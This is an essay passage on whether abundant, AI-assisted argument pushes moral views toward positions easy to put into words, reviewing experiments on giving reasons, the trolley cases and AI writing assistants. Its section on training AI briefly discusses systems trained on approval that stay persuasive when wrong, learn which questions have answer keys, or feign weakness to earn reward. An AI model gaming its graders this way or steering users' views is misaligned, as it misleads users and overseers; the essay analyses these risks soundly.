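People who credit argument with moral progress usually cite Clarkson, Bentham and Mill, because their conclusions now seem obviously right. A fairer test would list everything that people argued for at some date and see how much of it holds up. Nobody has such a list, but the complete works of one reformer give a rough idea. Bentham opposed slavery and cruelty to animals and supported votes for women. He also spent years promoting a prison where unseen inspectors could watch the inmates at any moment, and he planned a private company that would house the poor in hundreds of workhouses and put their children to work to make it profitable. He reached all of these conclusions in much the same way. Most people today would think he did better than his neighbours, but not so much better that anyone should have carried out his plans without further checks.

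Bentham's essay on sex between men shows that a compact argument can be right when almost everyone's intuition is against it, so a conclusion can't be rejected just because it feels wrong. Eugenics shows that such an argument can also win over educated people and be disastrously wrong. These two cases don't show how often each happens. Classroom studies, in which researchers give students a moral argument and record what they do next, can measure persuasion better because they also count the arguments that fail to persuade, but they can't show which conclusions had merit.

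The history has another gap, which more research would not fill. People today can recognise a good argument that won, such as the one against slavery, and a bad one that won but was later rejected, such as the one for eugenics. They can't easily recognise a bad argument that was never rejected, because they grew up believing its conclusion. If a compact argument led people to abandon a wise view that was hard to put into words two hundred years ago, few people would now miss that view, and Huemer's list of improvements would include its disappearance.

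## The case that the drift can be avoided

A wise view that died out because nobody could defend it might have survived if someone had put the case for it into words. AI systems are good at this, so they could help the views that abundant argument would otherwise put at a disadvantage. People could also learn to keep a view when they can't answer an argument against it, and developers could try to build AI that is right as well as convincing.

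### Finding the words

The doctrine of double effect shows that people can sometimes put a puzzling intuition into words. Most people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge can't explain why, but philosophers who shared the intuition worked out a principle with four conditions that others can learn and criticize. They tested it largely by inventing pairs of cases that differ in one respect and asking whether the verdict changes.

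A chatbot could do the same with one person in an evening. Suppose a man feels he shouldn't sell his late mother's piano, although nobody in the house plays it and he needs the money. The chatbot could ask whether he would mind giving it to a niece who plays, or selling it if his mother had bought it only a year before she died. If he'd happily give it to the niece, he doesn't much care about keeping the piano. He may be objecting to putting a price on it, and he can now give his wife that reason.

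Without help wording their moral views, people may be ignored because of how they talk. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, worries that philosophers who collect the public's moral views will dismiss some plausible ones because of how they are phrased. Fluent writers have always had an advantage in getting their views considered, and chatbots now offer it to nearly everyone.

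People seem to recognise their own opinions in what AI writes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit. The writers preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases. In about a third of all cases, they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better than their own words did. They weren't just saving effort, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

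In the toy model, a little more statable support for view B, the refusal to push, could delay or prevent the drift towards view A, "save the greater number". With one extra point for B, A overtakes it only when the weight people give to stated reasons passes 0.8, instead of 2/3. With two extra points, A never overtakes B. This assumes that AI finds new reasons for B and none for A. If it found one more point for each, raising A to 5 and B to 3, the tipping point would go back to 2/3. That seems unlikely for the footbridge, because the argument for saving the five can be stated in full in a sentence or two. On a question where neither side has said much yet, AI might help both equally.

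Putting the reasons for an intuition into words can also lead people to reject it. They often disown their verdict when they learn that physical contact influenced it, and perhaps they should. So this proposal would protect only intuitions whose reasons people still accept after seeing them. That will disappoint anyone who wants to keep every intuition, but it counts in the proposal's favour for anyone who cares about the intuitions' merit.

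### A statement that is too long, or not quite the same view

An accurate statement of a moral intuition may be too long for most people to read. Cushman and Greene point out that the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code takes pages of fine print to define murder, though one might expect lawyers to define it simply as intentionally causing another person to die.

Even the word "cause" is hard to define. One legal test counts an act as a cause of a death if the death would not have happened without it. Cushman and Greene imagine that Frank beats Bruce in a shooting competition. Without the prize money, Bruce can't afford to go home for Thanksgiving. His aunt Mary chokes to death at dinner, and Bruce, who knows how to resuscitate people, isn't there to save her. By this test, Frank's shot caused Mary's death. The test is short and clear, but hardly anyone would accept that result, so lawyers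 also use the concept of proximate cause, which fits people's judgments better but is much harder to define.

Defenders of double effect face the same choice between brevity and accuracy. "Nobody may use another person as a tool" is short, but Thomson's loop case, in which the side track rejoins the main line, looks like a counterexample. The doctrine's four conditions are more accurate, but few people will read them.

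How long a moral view takes to state matters less in some settings than others. Complicated legal principles have lasted for centuries, partly because judges apply them and the public doesn't have to. A chatbot can start with the short version of a view and add a qualification when someone raises a hard case, so nobody has to take in the whole doctrine at once. This would help a curious person with a free hour, but it would do little for a voter who sees one sentence from each side.

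A deeper worry is that the statement may replace the view it describes. Oakeshott would expect this, since he thought practical knowledge exists only in use. Cushman and Greene give a psychological reason to expect it, which is that the concepts people reason with explicitly don't match the ones behind their intuitions. They describe a brain-imaging study of the common judgment that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. A region associated with applying explicit rules was more active when people judged omissions, and it was most active in those who condemned them. If people were using a rule that excuses omissions, the region should have been most active in those who excused them most. People can state the rule afterwards, but the study found no sign that they had used it.

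Röttger and colleagues also found that readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers of the AI versions as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also saw less anger and disgust. The rise in perceived confidence was largest, at about 18 points, for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded least sure. People often sound unsure when their views are hard to put into words, so someone who writes "I can't really say why, but this bothers me" may get back a confident argument that no longer says they are bothered.

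These differences are measured against what people wrote unaided, which may not have expressed their opinions well either. Someone with a firm conviction may write a timid paragraph, and the AI version might then be closer to what they believe. But most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, and they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. Neither warning them about the effect nor instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance made a reliable difference.

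AI can also influence a view before it has fully formed. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had given the assistant an opinion. They interviewed 19 writers over replays of their sessions and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging the assistant's ideas before they had finished forming their own, and then built on what it offered. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the essays even when the writers had not accepted the suggested text, yet the writers felt fully in control.

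Suppose the man with the piano accepts the chatbot's sentence, "Selling it would put a price on her memory." His sister points out that their mother bought it second-hand and loved a bargain. He feels he has lost the argument, although his sister has answered only the chatbot's version of his reason for keeping the piano.

In the toy model, this would mean that B gains statable support but loses intuitive pull. If its statable support rises from 2 to 3 while its pull falls from 5 to 3, the tipping point is 2/3 again, so B gains nothing from the exercise. If its pull falls to 2, the tipping point drops to 1/2, which is worse for B than if nobody had argued for it.

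People can avoid some of the drift by writing their own draft before using AI. AI text shifted readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points across the scales when the AI was given only the writer's level of agreement with a proposal, and by 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. An assistant that asked questions without making suggestions might reduce the shift further. But developers may have little reason to build one. When Röttger and colleagues trained AI models to pick drafts that changed the writer's stance less, the distortion fell and people became less willing to use the text.

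### Keeping a view without an answer

People who can't put a view into words can still refuse to give it up. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, defends this habit. Psychologists call giving up after repeated failure "learned helplessness". The epistemic kind is giving up on judging arguments in a field where arguments have fooled you before.

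As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories each seemed unanswerable but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

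The better AI gets at arguing for any claim, true or false, the less a reader learns from finding an argument convincing. Suppose she thinks a surprising moral claim has a 10% chance of being right. If writers can produce a convincing case for 90% of the true claims like it and only 30% of the false ones, then reading a convincing case should raise her estimate to 25%, since 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. If AI can produce one for 99% of the true claims and 97% of the false ones, her estimate should stay at about 10%. She can still learn something from an argument by checking its premises, if she has a way to check them.

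AI also makes Alexander's escape route easy to take. Anyone who feels cornered by an argument can ask a chatbot for an equally good case against it, and for a third position that contradicts both. If all three seem unanswerable, they have learned that an argument can seem unanswerable to them and still be wrong. But when one side is plainly right, the exercise can make a settled question look open, as Frederick Douglass feared.

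### What a valid argument proves

Moral philosophers often refuse to follow an argument, even though refusing sounds irrational. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which he first outlined in 1951, depends on such refusals. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes the method as giving intuitions real but limited weight, so when a principle conflicts with an intuitive verdict, either may have to be given up.

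Nearly everyone judges it wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy person to save five dying patients, and philosophers keep revising the principle behind that verdict. They do not have to approve of the operation while they look for a better principle. On another question they may keep the principle and drop the verdict, as people have done when they noticed that they cared less about victims of another race.

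This is possible because a person can respond consistently to a valid argument either by accepting its conclusion or by rejecting the conclusion along with at least one premise. The argument alone doesn't establish which response is right.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that two attractive principles can conflict. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. The first principle is that each person should decide what he himself reads, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, and the libertine reading it is better than nobody reading it. The second is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is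 better, and both men prefer the prude to read it rather than the libertine. Together, the principles rank the outcomes in a circle: the prude reading it is better than the libertine reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than the prude reading it. Anyone who wants a ranking without circles has to give up one of the principles, and the proof doesn't show which.

Mintz-Woo bases his account of the role of moral philosophers on this point. He doubts that they know which moral theory is true, or that anyone could identify those who did. But they are good at working out what each theory implies. The public can then compare theories together with their consequences, and a person who finds a consequence absurd can treat the argument for it as a *reductio*, a reason to reject a premise. Comparing theories this way also guards against the common mistake of dropping a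 theory over an unwelcome implication that all its rivals share.

He guesses that spelling out a theory's consequences makes it seem more ridiculous to people who already disagree with it, and he would like someone to test this. If he is right, abundant argument might hurt some easily stated views. "Save the greater number" sounds best to people who haven't heard of the case in which a surgeon kills one patient to save five others with his organs, and a chatbot will describe that case if they ask for objections.

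Mintz-Woo also thinks that a philosopher may argue for one theory when others will argue for its rivals, but that a lone adviser should lay out the range of theories. A chatbot in a private conversation is usually a lone adviser. By this standard, it should show a user what several moral views imply, even if the user asked only for the best argument.

### What this would have protected in the past

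An English merchant who couldn't answer Clarkson's essay against slavery could have used all of this. He could have said that clever people can prove anything and that he would stick with what respectable men believed. He could also have pointed out, correctly, that the essay showed only what he had to accept to keep defending slavery, and then accepted it by denying that Africans were his equals. Mill's opponents, whose opinions hardened with each lost argument, could also have used the advice to discount unanswerable arguments to conclude that they were being sensible.

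Alexander concedes much of this on Slate Star Codex. He describes the habit as a social safety valve and thinks most people should have it. But he grants that people without it, though more likely to become terrorists or cranks, are the only ones who can discover that something everyone accepts is wrong. A society would then need a few people who follow arguments wherever they lead and a majority who wait. If the majority had waited in this way before rejecting slavery, enslaved people would have had to wait for their freedom.

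Alexander's own solution also works less well in ethics. In ancient history he could defer to the professors, who had evidence he lacked. Moral philosophers disagree about almost everything, so someone who stops judging moral arguments will mostly fall back on what the people around him believe. In 1927 the respectable people around Oliver Wendell Holmes believed in sterilisation. A commenter on Alexander's essay points out that Pierce Butler, the one judge who voted against it, gave no reasons. Butler was right, but because he didn't explain his vote, nobody could tell whether he had a good reason or was just being stubborn.

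People could limit the damage by being more suspicious of an unanswerable argument for hurting someone than of one for leaving someone alone. This rule would have favoured Clarkson's case against slavery and Bentham's case against punishing homosexuality in 1785, and Carrie Buck's case against being sterilised in 1927. It would also stop the surgeon from killing the young man for his organs. But it assumes that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which utilitarians deny, and it wouldn't help people who suffer mainly from neglect. It still seems a good rule of thumb, because someone who wrongly holds back can often act later, whereas a sterilisation is hard to undo.

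### Training AI to be right

Helping people resist bad arguments would matter less if AI were convincing only when it was right. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and moral philosophy, argued in 2026 that developers are likely to build AI that is convincing even when it is wrong. The obvious way to make an AI system better at philosophy is to have professional philosophers grade its arguments, which rewards arguments for sounding right to philosophers. Philosophers work with explicit arguments for a living, so their grades might also favour views that are easy to state.

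Dickens suggests a remedy: reversing the reward whenever someone can prove the graders wrong. If an AI system argued for a false answer to a mathematical problem and a grader approved, the training would penalise the system for that approval. Over many rounds, the system should get worse at making false claims convincing. The hope is that it would also get worse at this in ethics, where nobody can prove the graders wrong.

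The effects of training do sometimes spread like this. Developers who tune a model to behave badly in one narrow way may find that it behaves badly in others. But the system might instead learn to tell which questions have an answer key, and stay as persuasive as ever on the rest. Dickens wants a system that really is bad at arguing for falsehoods, not one that pretends to be in order to earn the reward. He concedes that his method probably wouldn't work and might even increase the risk. He offers it mainly because current training makes the problem worse, and he suspects that a better method exists.

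Bentham's Bulldog describes two other routes. In one, philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and the best systems then grade the next generation. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. Graders who look only for skill in reasoning would also struggle to credit a sound judgment that came without an argument.

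The AI researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other route. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions. They would then trust whichever did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, to handle questions without them. In the toy model, this means finding the best value of *w*, the weight given to stated reasons, by experiment. This is the fairest of these schemes to hard-to-state views, because developers don't assume in advance that explicit reasons deserve more weight. But the best *w* for forecasting elections may work poorly for deciding whether a remark was a betrayal. Bentham's Bulldog admits that ethics may call for different methods, and that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions.

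Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, doubts that ethics has, even in principle, a set of correct answers to check against. People may care about extending their values in a way particular to humans, and training an AI to do this could be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics. He also describes a problem with simply asking people. A highly capable AI may foresee that a person's answer will depend on how it explains the question, in which case it can't ask her without influencing her answer. The same would be true of an AI trying to help her put an intuition into words.

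### Reasons that people can check

Suppose the training succeeds, and an AI system acquires sound moral judgment that it can't fully put into words, like McDowell's kind person. A hospital asks it about a plan that would save lives by every measure in the report. The system says the plan would be wrong but can't explain why. It may have noticed something important, or it may have picked up a quirk in training. If a nurse with thirty years on the wards said the same, the managers would know how her earlier misgivings had turned out. They have no such record for a new system, and its developers may have trained it on people's approval, which would give it something like an interest in pleasing people.

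At least while AI advisers are new, their advice should rest on reasons people can check, even though this discards any wisdom the systems can't express. Irving and colleagues accepted a similar loss when they proposed AI debate.

Proofs like Sen's are the easiest reasons to check in moral philosophy. In *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, Dickens suggests that AI could search for new ones, since the mathematics is seldom hard and the hard part is finding a combination of principles that reveals something. In a quick trial in April 2026, he asked Anthropic's Claude for three. He thought one was somewhat interesting and two were not, and one of those two was a special case of Sen's result. A reader then noticed that another of the proofs included an unused principle. Later models may well do better, but the trial shows the advantage of a proof over a verdict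 given without reasons, because a stranger could find the flaw.

This safeguard also strengthens the drift. If AI advisers may offer only checkable reasons, the more people consult them, the more of what they hear will favour views that are easy to state. The hospital can offset some of this by asking for checkable reasons from the AI but not from everyone else involved. A committee could find no fault in the AI's case for the plan and still vote no because the nurses who would have to carry it out are sure it's wrong.

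## Does having to give reasons change what people judge right?

A nurse who is sure that a hospital's plan is wrong may become less sure when the committee asks her why. The argument for the drift assumes that something like this happens often. In the toy model, a hard-to-state view loses support as people give more weight to stated reasons, and the most obvious way to make people give them more weight is to ask for reasons. Some of the clearest evidence that asking for reasons can change people's minds comes from experiments on taste.

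### Posters and the easiest thing to say

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the others were a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with jokey captions. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the written reasons away, and the women rated the posters. The experimenter then unexpectedly let each woman choose a poster to take home, and left the room while she chose.

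Twenty of the 21 women who had not given reasons (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they had hung the poster up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied.

Wilson and colleagues think people often don't know why they like something, so when asked, they give whatever reasons are easiest to say. A woman who likes a Monet may struggle to explain its appeal but find it easy to say that a haystack is a boring subject. She then adopts the attitude her reasons imply. What the women wrote fits this explanation. Women who gave no reasons strongly preferred the paintings to the humorous posters. But those who gave reasons listed about twice as many for liking the posters as for disliking them,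 and only slightly more for liking the paintings than for disliking them. The attitude expressed in a woman's reasons also correlated strongly with her later ratings (0.93 on average).

On this account, the reasons faded over the following weeks, the women's usual way of looking at pictures returned, and some regretted their choice. But women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied on average than the others, though not as dissatisfied as those who took a humorous poster. This fits the account less well, because if the regret came only from choosing the wrong poster, these women should have been as happy as the others. With 14 women in one group and six in the other, the difference could be chance, but giving reasons may also make people less satisfied with a choice it didn't change.

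Two years earlier, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had compared students' preferences with expert opinion. Among 49 students who tasted strawberry jams, those who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than those who didn't. In a second study, of 243 students choosing courses, analysing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion. Rating every feature of every course had the same effect, apparently because it made the courses seem alike. But people who disagree with experts about jam may just have different tastes, as Wilson and colleagues later acknowledged. The poster study avoids this problem by using the women's own later satisfaction as the standard.

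The effect on satisfaction seemed to occur mainly among women who had taken few art courses. The sample was too small to establish this, but Wilson and two other researchers had similarly found that analysing their reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of well-informed people. Knowledgeable people probably have more consistent beliefs, so whichever reason comes to mind tends to support what they already think. If moral views work the same way, having to give reasons would mostly change the views of people who have little practice at giving them.

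### From taste to morality

A woman who hangs a poster on her wall will find out whether she likes it, but she has no comparable way to find out whether her verdict on the footbridge case was right. If she gives up that verdict when asked for reasons and returns to it a month later, her return shows that the verdict is persistent, but not that it is right, since prejudices are persistent too. Wilson and colleagues mention racial prejudice as a feeling that people might do well to change by examining the reasons for it.

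Giving reasons changes people's minds only when the reasons that come easily to them conflict with what they feel. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones, so analysing them does no harm. Some moral judgments are as easy to explain. Nearly everyone can say why it is wrong to kick a dog, and saying so won't make them doubt it. Other moral judgments may be harder to explain, like a liking for Monet. Researchers need to know which judgments people can explain before they can predict how having to give reasons will affect morality.

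### Which principles people can explain

Cushman and colleagues measured this for three principles, using judgments from 332 people. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. One story, used in three pairs, has a man pull a lever that drops someone off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the body stops the boxcar and saves five people. In one of the stories paired with it, the man lets the person fall by not pulling a lever that would prevent the fall. In another, he pushes the person with his hands. In the third, the lever diverts the boxcar to a side track and, as a side effect, drops someone onto that track.

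On average, people judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, harm by physical contact worse than harm at a distance, and harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. The researchers then showed people pairs of stories they had judged in line with one of these principles and asked them to explain why they had judged the two differently. They counted an explanation as adequate if it mentioned any real difference between the stories that could account for the judgments.

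| Response when asked to explain | Act or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an adequate explanation | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit their own judgments | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Said they were unsure how to explain | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

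Some explanations fall into more than one row. Some people blamed a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, and did so far more often when explaining double effect or physical contact than when explaining acts and omissions, although the researchers had built all the stories the same way. Cushman and colleagues conclude that some of these people were inventing excuses because they couldn't justify their judgments.

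If people drop judgments they can't defend, having to give reasons should weaken double effect most. It should weaken the contact principle somewhat, because many people can state that principle but reject it once they do. It should hardly affect the principle that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. If everyone who denied a moral difference between the two stories went on to judge them alike, about one in six of the judgments that followed double effect would disappear, compared with one in eight for contact and one in fifty for acts and omissions.

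A change like this would be an example of the drift, but it would not make anyone a utilitarian, because utilitarians reject all three principles. People who stopped applying double effect but still distinguished between acts and omissions would remain deontologists, with a cruder view than before.

But the study doesn't show that the change would happen, because the researchers didn't ask people to judge the stories again after they had explained their first judgments. Someone who writes "I can't explain it" may give the same answer the next day.

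### Seeing both cases together

Hauser and colleagues have some evidence about how people apply double effect when they notice that they are relying on it. In their matched pair of switch cases, among people who saw one of the two before any other case, approval was 16 points higher when the death was a side effect than when it was a means. If reading other cases didn't affect people's judgments, at least 16% of people would answer the two cases differently. Only 5.8% of those who judged both in one session did.

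So more than half of the effect disappeared before anyone asked for a reason. Some people may have overlooked the difference, since the two texts were otherwise identical. Others may have seen it and thought they couldn't justify treating the cases differently. The yes-or-no question probably made the loss look larger than it was. Cushman and colleagues' participants also judged both stories of each pair in one session, but on a seven-point scale. They still rated harm as a means worse in all six pairs, though the difference was 0.3 points or less in four of them. Many people may feel that using someone as a means is a little worse but not want that to decide whether an act is permissible.

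Hauser and colleagues also wrote to people who had seen only one of the matched cases and whose answer was compatible with double effect, asking them to judge the other case, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 33% judged the two cases differently. This figure can't be compared directly with the 5.8%, because the researchers had selected these people by their first answer. But it does show that a good number of people will follow double effect when they have had time to forget the other case. Only 23 of them gave usable explanations, and just three of those were adequate.

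People who had some exposure to moral philosophy were better at explaining why they would turn the trolley but not push the man. Of those whose explanations could be classified, 41% gave an adequate one, compared with 27% of the others. They also seemed to follow double effect more closely, with a gap of 25 points between the matched cases, compared with 13 points among everyone else. This fits the idea that having words for an intuition protects it. However, people who are drawn to such distinctions may be more likely to study philosophy. Hauser and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the two groups in how often individuals judged the matched cases differently in one session.

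### Asking for reasons before the judgment

A more direct experiment is to ask some people to think of reasons before they judge and compare their judgments with other people's. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) did this in three experiments, reported in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*. They used the CNI model, which separates three influences that the trolley cases mix together. Someone who approves of pushing the man may care a great deal about the number of deaths, care little about the rule against killing, or just prefer acting to doing nothing.

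The model separates these influences by using four versions of each dilemma. In an invented example, a harbour official can turn away a ship carrying a sick sailor, who will then die. This saves fifty townspeople from a deadly infection in one version, and only from colds in another. In the other two versions, the ship is anchored offshore, and the official can save the sailor's life by bringing him in for treatment. This gives the townspeople colds in one version and kills fifty of them in the other. Someone who considers only consequences would turn the ship away to save the fifty, and would bring the sailor in if that only caused colds. Someone who follows only the norm, which is not to cause a death and to prevent one where possible, would never turn the ship away and would always bring the sailor in. Someone who just prefers inaction would do nothing in all four versions.

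The model then treats each judgment as having up to three steps:

1. With probability *C*, consequences decide, and the person approves of the act if it does more good than harm.
2. If they don't, then with probability *N* the norm decides.
3. If neither decides, the person opposes the act with probability *I* and approves of it with probability 1 − *I*.

In trolley-type dilemmas, the act breaks a norm but does more good than harm. People can approve of it because of its consequences, or because neither the consequences nor the norm decides their answer and they lean towards action. The chance of approval is therefore *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*), where *C* is the probability that consequences decide the answer, *N* is the probability that the norm decides it if consequences don't, and *I* is the probability of favouring inaction if neither does. Across the three experiments, *C* was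 0.26, *N* was 0.56 and *I* was 0.54 for the 549 people who did not think about reasons, which gives a chance of about 0.41. For the 368 who did, *C* and *I* were the same but *N* was 0.61, which lowers the chance to about 0.39.

A study that used only trolley-type dilemmas would probably miss such a small change, and Ng and colleagues found no reliable effect when they looked at those dilemmas alone. The pattern is easier to see across all four types. These are the shares of acts that people approved:

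| Type of dilemma | Not thinking about reasons | Thinking about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, which does more good than harm | 41% | 39% |
| Norm forbids the act, which does more harm than good | 15% | 13% |
| Norm calls for the act, which does more good than harm | 83% | 85% |
| Norm calls for the act, which does more harm than good | 56% | 58% |

People who thought about reasons approved of slightly fewer acts that a norm forbids and slightly more that a norm requires, whatever the consequences. Their sensitivity to norms was higher in all three experiments, by 0.54 standard deviations among 165 American online workers, 0.36 among 249 students, and 0.36 among 503 participants in Britain. Sensitivity to consequences rose only among the students and did not change in the combined data. The preference for inaction moved in opposite directions in the first two experiments,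 so those shifts were probably due to chance.

In the third experiment, a group who paused to think about their gut reactions were no more sensitive to norms than people who went with their gut. The groups took about the same amount of time. The difference therefore seems to come from thinking about reasons, not just from thinking for longer.

Sensitivity to norms rose when people had to give reasons. This is good evidence against one version of the worry, that having to give reasons makes people more utilitarian. If it did, sensitivity to consequences should have risen or sensitivity to norms should have fallen. The result also fits poorly with Greene's view, which links deontological judgments to automatic reactions and consequentialist judgments to reasoning.

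Many norms, such as "don't kill people" and "help someone who is in danger", are as easy to state as "save the greater number", so this result is not evidence against the drift as defined. People who think about reasons may follow such rules more closely because the rules come to mind readily, which is how the drift would look among deontologists. Ng and colleagues' dilemmas did not vary how easily people could state the norm. To test for the drift, researchers would have to ask half their participants for reasons before they judged Cushman's pairs. If the drift is real, asking for reasons should shrink the gap between judgments of means and side effects but not the gap between judgments of acts and omissions.

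It is also unclear why sensitivity to norms rose. Ng and colleagues did not measure what people were thinking about as they judged, but they suggest that some may have wanted to look good. They had told people in the reasons groups to expect questions about their judgments, and had told those relying on intuition that they would not have to explain themselves. Other research shows that people think better of those who follow norms than of those who maximise good outcomes. If wanting to look good explains the result, having to give reasons pushes people towards whatever their audience approves of, which could be a view that is hard to put into words. In the poster study, by contrast, the women had no audience, because they knew that nobody would collect what they wrote. Someone who discusses a moral question alone with a chatbot may be in a similar position.

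The size of the effect is uncertain too. It became much smaller when Ng and colleagues left out five dilemmas with possible design problems, and when they calculated the three influences differently, though its direction stayed the same. The CNI model also has critics, including the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin.

### When a number competes with a principle

Comparing options can change judgments even if nobody asks for reasons. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) describes an experiment on how much people would pay for ice cream. People who saw only 7 ounces in an overfilled 5-ounce cup would pay more than people who saw only 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, but people who saw both would pay more for the 8 ounces. Here the comparison clearly helped, because it drew attention to the amount of ice cream rather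 than the size of the cup.

Bartels tried something similar with seven problems about public policy. In one, a disease will kill 600 children. One official who doesn't want to kill any child with the vaccine decides against using it, and all 600 die. Another official calculates that the vaccine will kill 480 children, and uses it anyway. A group of 48 students rated such officials one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 8. About two months later, 32 of them rated both officials in each problem together.

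About half the students had said the harm in the vaccine problem was unacceptable however great the benefits. When they rated one official at a time, they gave an average of 2.2 to the one who vaccinated and 3.6 to the one who didn't. When they rated both together, the averages were 5.2 and 3.6 respectively. In all seven problems, students who saw the officials together preferred the one who acted and caused the smaller loss.

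This goes against the simplest prediction from Cushman's figures. People can easily say that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, yet this principle lost influence, probably because the competing view was even easier to state. In the footbridge stories that Cushman and colleagues paired, the number of deaths was the same, so people had no numerical reason to prefer either. Bartels's students could simply say that 480 deaths are fewer than 600. Being easy to state may therefore help a view only when the competing view isn't easier to state. The toy model works the same way, because its outcome depends on the gap between the two views' statable support.

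The evidence is weak, though. Bartels did not assign students at random to see the officials separately or together, so some may have changed their ratings because they had thought about the problems before. Even when they saw one official at a time, the students on average gave slightly more approval to officials who acted, so the principle about acts and omissions had little influence in most of these problems. The students also weren't asked for reasons, and they might have paid more attention to norms, as Ng's participants did, if they had needed to defend their ratings to someone.

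In another study, Bartels changed people's answers by adding description. Participants read 14 dilemmas in which six people would die unless someone harmed one person, and on average 45% said they would do the harm. This rose to 54% when 20 people were at risk instead of six. It fell to 37% when six were at risk but the dilemma included an extra line or two about the victim's terror or the horror of the act, so a short description had about as much effect as 14 extra lives. The description had the largest effect in a story about hostages who can go free if one of them kills another. Mentioning the knife and the other hostages' screams reduced the share who said they would kill from 53% to 19%.

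This suggests that people can defend a hard-to-state view by describing what an act would be like, without finding premises for the view. A chatbot could help them do this. But description works for bad views as well, and someone could use it to stir up disgust at a harmless couple.

### Arguments that come after the verdict

People often have a moral view before they hear the arguments against it. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. Ng and colleagues report that people rarely changed their decisions, whichever reasons they read. Rehren (2020) measured how stable moral judgments are over time and found that reasons could not easily explain the changes.

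If these results hold outside the laboratory, abundant argument should have the most influence on questions about which people have not yet made up their minds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new medical technology before forming an opinion resembles Ng's participants, while someone who has held a view on abortion for thirty years is more like Stanley's.

Small effects could still add up over many conversations, as in the calculation where each round of exchange raised the odds by 5%. An experiment mentioned by Wilson and colleagues suggests that they may not, because analysing reasons on four occasions changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once. But people who keep analysing their own reasons probably go over the same few, while a chatbot can supply new ones, so experiments with AI-written arguments are a better test.

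The best-known evidence that people keep moral judgments they can't defend comes from their responses to a story about two siblings who sleep together once. In *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), an interviewer challenged people's reasons for condemning the siblings, for example by pointing out that nobody was harmed. Many people ran out of reasons but still said the sex was wrong, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding. Haidt told The Believer that some were flustered, while others were what Scott Murphy, the student who ran the experiment, called "comfortably dumbfounded".

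But the arguments did have some effect. The share of people who said that what the siblings did was all right rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, so about one in seven of those who did not accept it at first changed their minds in a single conversation. They may not have still thought so a week later, given what the poster study found.

The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe a follow-up in which some people had to do a second mental task during the interview. They became dumbfounded more often, but their judgments were the same and they were no easier to persuade. For these people, at least, being less able to find reasons did not weaken the judgment. The evidence for dumbfounding was narrow for a long time. The doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) pointed out that the direct support still came from one study.

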